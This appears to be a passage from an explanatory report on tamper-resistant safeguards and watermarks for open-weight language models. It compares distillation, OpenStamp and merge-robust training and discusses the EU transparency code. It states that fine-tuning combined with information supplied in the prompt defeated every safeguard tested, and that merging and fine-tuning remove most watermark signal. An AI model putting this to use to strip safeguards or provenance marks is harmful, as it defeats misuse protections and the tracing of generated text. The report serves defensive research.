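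Models with both filtering and circuit breaking did best across the range of attacks. Filtering is weak when the prompt contains the information, but circuit breaking made the models fail to answer even then. No model withstood fine-tuning combined with information supplied in the prompt.

A developer should weigh the cost of tampering against its value to everyone who might use the altered model. Suppose undoing a safeguard costs $50,000 and the person who does it publishes the model. If 10,000 people download it, the cost is $5 each. Tamper resistance therefore protects the public most before someone first removes the safeguard and shares the result. It also prevents people from losing a safeguard by accident, but only if the safeguard survives ordinary fine-tuning, which circuit breaking did not.

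### Teaching a model to mark its own text

Text watermarks added during sampling disappear along with the filters when people run the weights themselves. Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues conclude in *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) that a watermark for an open-weight model has to change the model's own probabilities, so that ordinary sampling produces watermarked text.

The usual way to do this is called distillation. The developer uses the original model with an ordinary watermark as a teacher and a copy of the model as a student. Both process the same text. At each position the watermarking software calculates the teacher's marked probabilities, and training adjusts the student's weights to bring its unaided probabilities closer to them. In symbols, training minimises the sum over all positions t of

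KL(q<sub>t</sub> ‖ p<sub>t</sub>) = Σ q<sub>t</sub> ln(q<sub>t</sub> / p<sub>t</sub>)

Here q<sub>t</sub> is the teacher's marked distribution, p<sub>t</sub> is the student's, and the sum on the right covers every token in the vocabulary. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical.

If the green-list watermark has a bonus of δ = 2, and the original model gives "grey" (green) and "overcast" (red) a 50% chance each, the teacher's watermarked probabilities are 88% and 12%. The student starts at 50% each, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.33, and training pushes it towards 88% and 12%. The student never receives the secret key, but it learns from many examples which words to favour after which others. The developer can then detect the watermark with the usual count of green tokens.

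The student has to learn a huge number of such preferences, and it does so imperfectly. In *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026) distilled a green list into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. At a false positive rate of 1%, they detected the mark in 98.7% of English passages, compared with 100% when software added it during sampling. The model's score on a test of school mathematics fell from 85.0% to 82.5%.

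A developer can also edit the weights directly. Bakshi, Rastogi and Pruthi (2026), in *OpenStamp*, change only the final layer, which turns the model's internal state into a score for each token. They add a fixed matrix to it, the product of three smaller steps:

ΔW = G S P

P converts the internal state into a rough representation of the text's meaning, S uses this to select from a fixed set of green lists, and G raises the scores of the tokens on the selected list. In practice, S often selects a mixture of lists. The list depends on meaning rather than the exact preceding word, so a paraphrase will probably produce a similar list. After another model paraphrased text from a marked Llama-2 model, the detection rate was 91%, compared with 60% for a distilled green list.

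To detect the OpenStamp mark, the developer calculates each token's probability under the marked and the original model, and averages the logarithm of the ratio. As with the trained SynthID-Text detector, the developer has to set the detection threshold from samples of unmarked text, and that threshold may fail badly on a different kind of text. OpenStamp also requires the developer to keep the original final layer secret, so it is no use for a model whose unmarked weights are already public.

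A mark in open weights also proves less than one from a hosted service. Anyone can download the model and use it to write marked text on any subject, so the mark doesn't show whether the developer had any part in producing the text. Gloaguen and colleagues don't treat forgery as a basic problem for these marks, because an attacker who wants harmful marked text can generate it with the model itself.

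### Marks after compression, merging and fine-tuning

People routinely modify open-weight models, usually for reasons other than removing a watermark. They compress a model by storing each weight in fewer bits so that it fits on a smaller machine. They merge models by averaging the weights of two versions, for instance to combine one that is good at German with one that is good at mathematics. They also fine-tune models on their own material. Gloaguen and colleagues call a watermark durable if it survives such changes.

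Their tests, published in February 2025, used Llama-2 with 7 billion parameters and 100 passages of 200 tokens for each result. They accepted a false positive rate of 5%, which makes the marks easier to detect. Compression barely affected detection. A distilled green list was detectable in 99% of passages before compression and in 98% to 99% after it, even with only 4 bits per weight. This makes sense because compression is meant to leave the model's output unchanged, and the mark is part of that output.

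Merging reduced detection much more. Detection fell to 50% when the merged model was an equal mix of the marked model and its unmarked original, and to 17% when the original made up 70% of the mix.

Full fine-tuning on general web text cut detection of the watermark to 35% after 500 steps and 22% after 2,500. Detection was still 55% after 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on mathematics, and 99% with a lighter form of fine-tuning that changes far fewer numbers. The watermark is a slight preference for certain words, which training on ordinary text does not reinforce. Training on mathematics mostly affects how the model writes about mathematics, so more of the watermark survives in its writing on other subjects.

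Longer distillation helps somewhat. Gloaguen and colleagues taught the green list to a small GPT-2 model with 9 billion tokens instead of the usual 40 million or so. After 2,500 steps of fine-tuning on web text, the detection rate was 63% instead of 47%, at a 1% false positive rate. Doing this for a large model would be expensive.

In July 2026 Scharff and colleagues applied the idea behind tamper-resistant training to merging. At each step of distillation, their software temporarily mixes the marked model with the unmarked original in a random proportion. It then measures how far the mixture is from the marked teacher and adjusts the marked model to reduce the difference, so the model learns a mark that still works after such mixing.

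They then fine-tuned one copy on German and another on mathematics and merged the two equally. With one common merging method, detection in German text was 70%, compared with 22% for a mark distilled in the usual way. In mathematical text it was 53%, compared with 8%. Detection in German was higher after the merge than for either model before it, perhaps because the two had lost different parts of the mark.

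The training did not protect against fine-tuning itself. Before merging, the German version's watermark was detectable in only 17% of German passages and 34% of English ones, about the same as with ordinary distillation. The training also helped less in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model. When that model was merged in equal parts with its unwatermarked original, the detection rate was 45% with the new training and 27% without it.

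OpenStamp, from August 2026, did better against some kinds of fine-tuning. Bakshi and colleagues fine-tuned a marked Llama-2 model to follow instructions, a very common change. They still detected the mark in every news-style passage it wrote, but in only 70% of its answers to instructions. They detected a distilled green-list mark in 95% of the passages and 9% of the answers. With longer training on general web text, OpenStamp lasted better than the other marks they tested, but all the marks weakened.

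| | Distilled green list (Gloaguen and colleagues) | Green list trained for merging (Scharff and colleagues) | OpenStamp (Bakshi and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 5% | 1% | 1% |
| Detection before any change | 99% | 98% in English | 99.8% |
| After compression to 4 bits | 98–99% | – | 100% |
| After an equal merge | 50%, with the unmarked original | 47% in English to 70% in German, two fine-tuned versions | – |
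| After fine-tuning | 22% on web text, 55% on mathematics | 34% in English and 17% in German, on German text | 100% on news, 70% on answers, on instructions |

The columns are not directly comparable, because the models, false positive rates and kinds of fine-tuning differ. Watermarks seem to be improving, and the problem of compression is close to solved, but fine-tuning still removes or weakens them. Fine-tuning matters most, because adapting a model is one of the main reasons to download it. All the passages were also unedited model output, and editing will weaken the mark further.

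### What the EU Code asks of open-weight developers

The first draft of the EU's Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, from December 2025, expected signatories that publish model weights to build a watermark into them. The final version, from June 2026, only encourages this.

The evidence supports the change. The AI Act requires only what is technically feasible, and the best published tests at the time showed that ordinary fine-tuning removed most of the watermark signal. Meeting a firm expectation would have made models slightly worse in return for a watermark that many users would soon remove by accident. Such an expectation could also have discouraged developers from signing.

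Even under the softer wording, companies offering their own products in the EU must mark the output if those products are built on an open-weight model. A company that runs the model itself can add an ordinary watermark during sampling, without relying on one in the weights.

The gap in watermarking is text from people who run a model on their own machines. A watermark in the weights would help identify text from those who compress the model but don't otherwise change it, so it is worth encouraging. It would do little about people who deliberately avoid watermarks, because they can keep using an older model without one.
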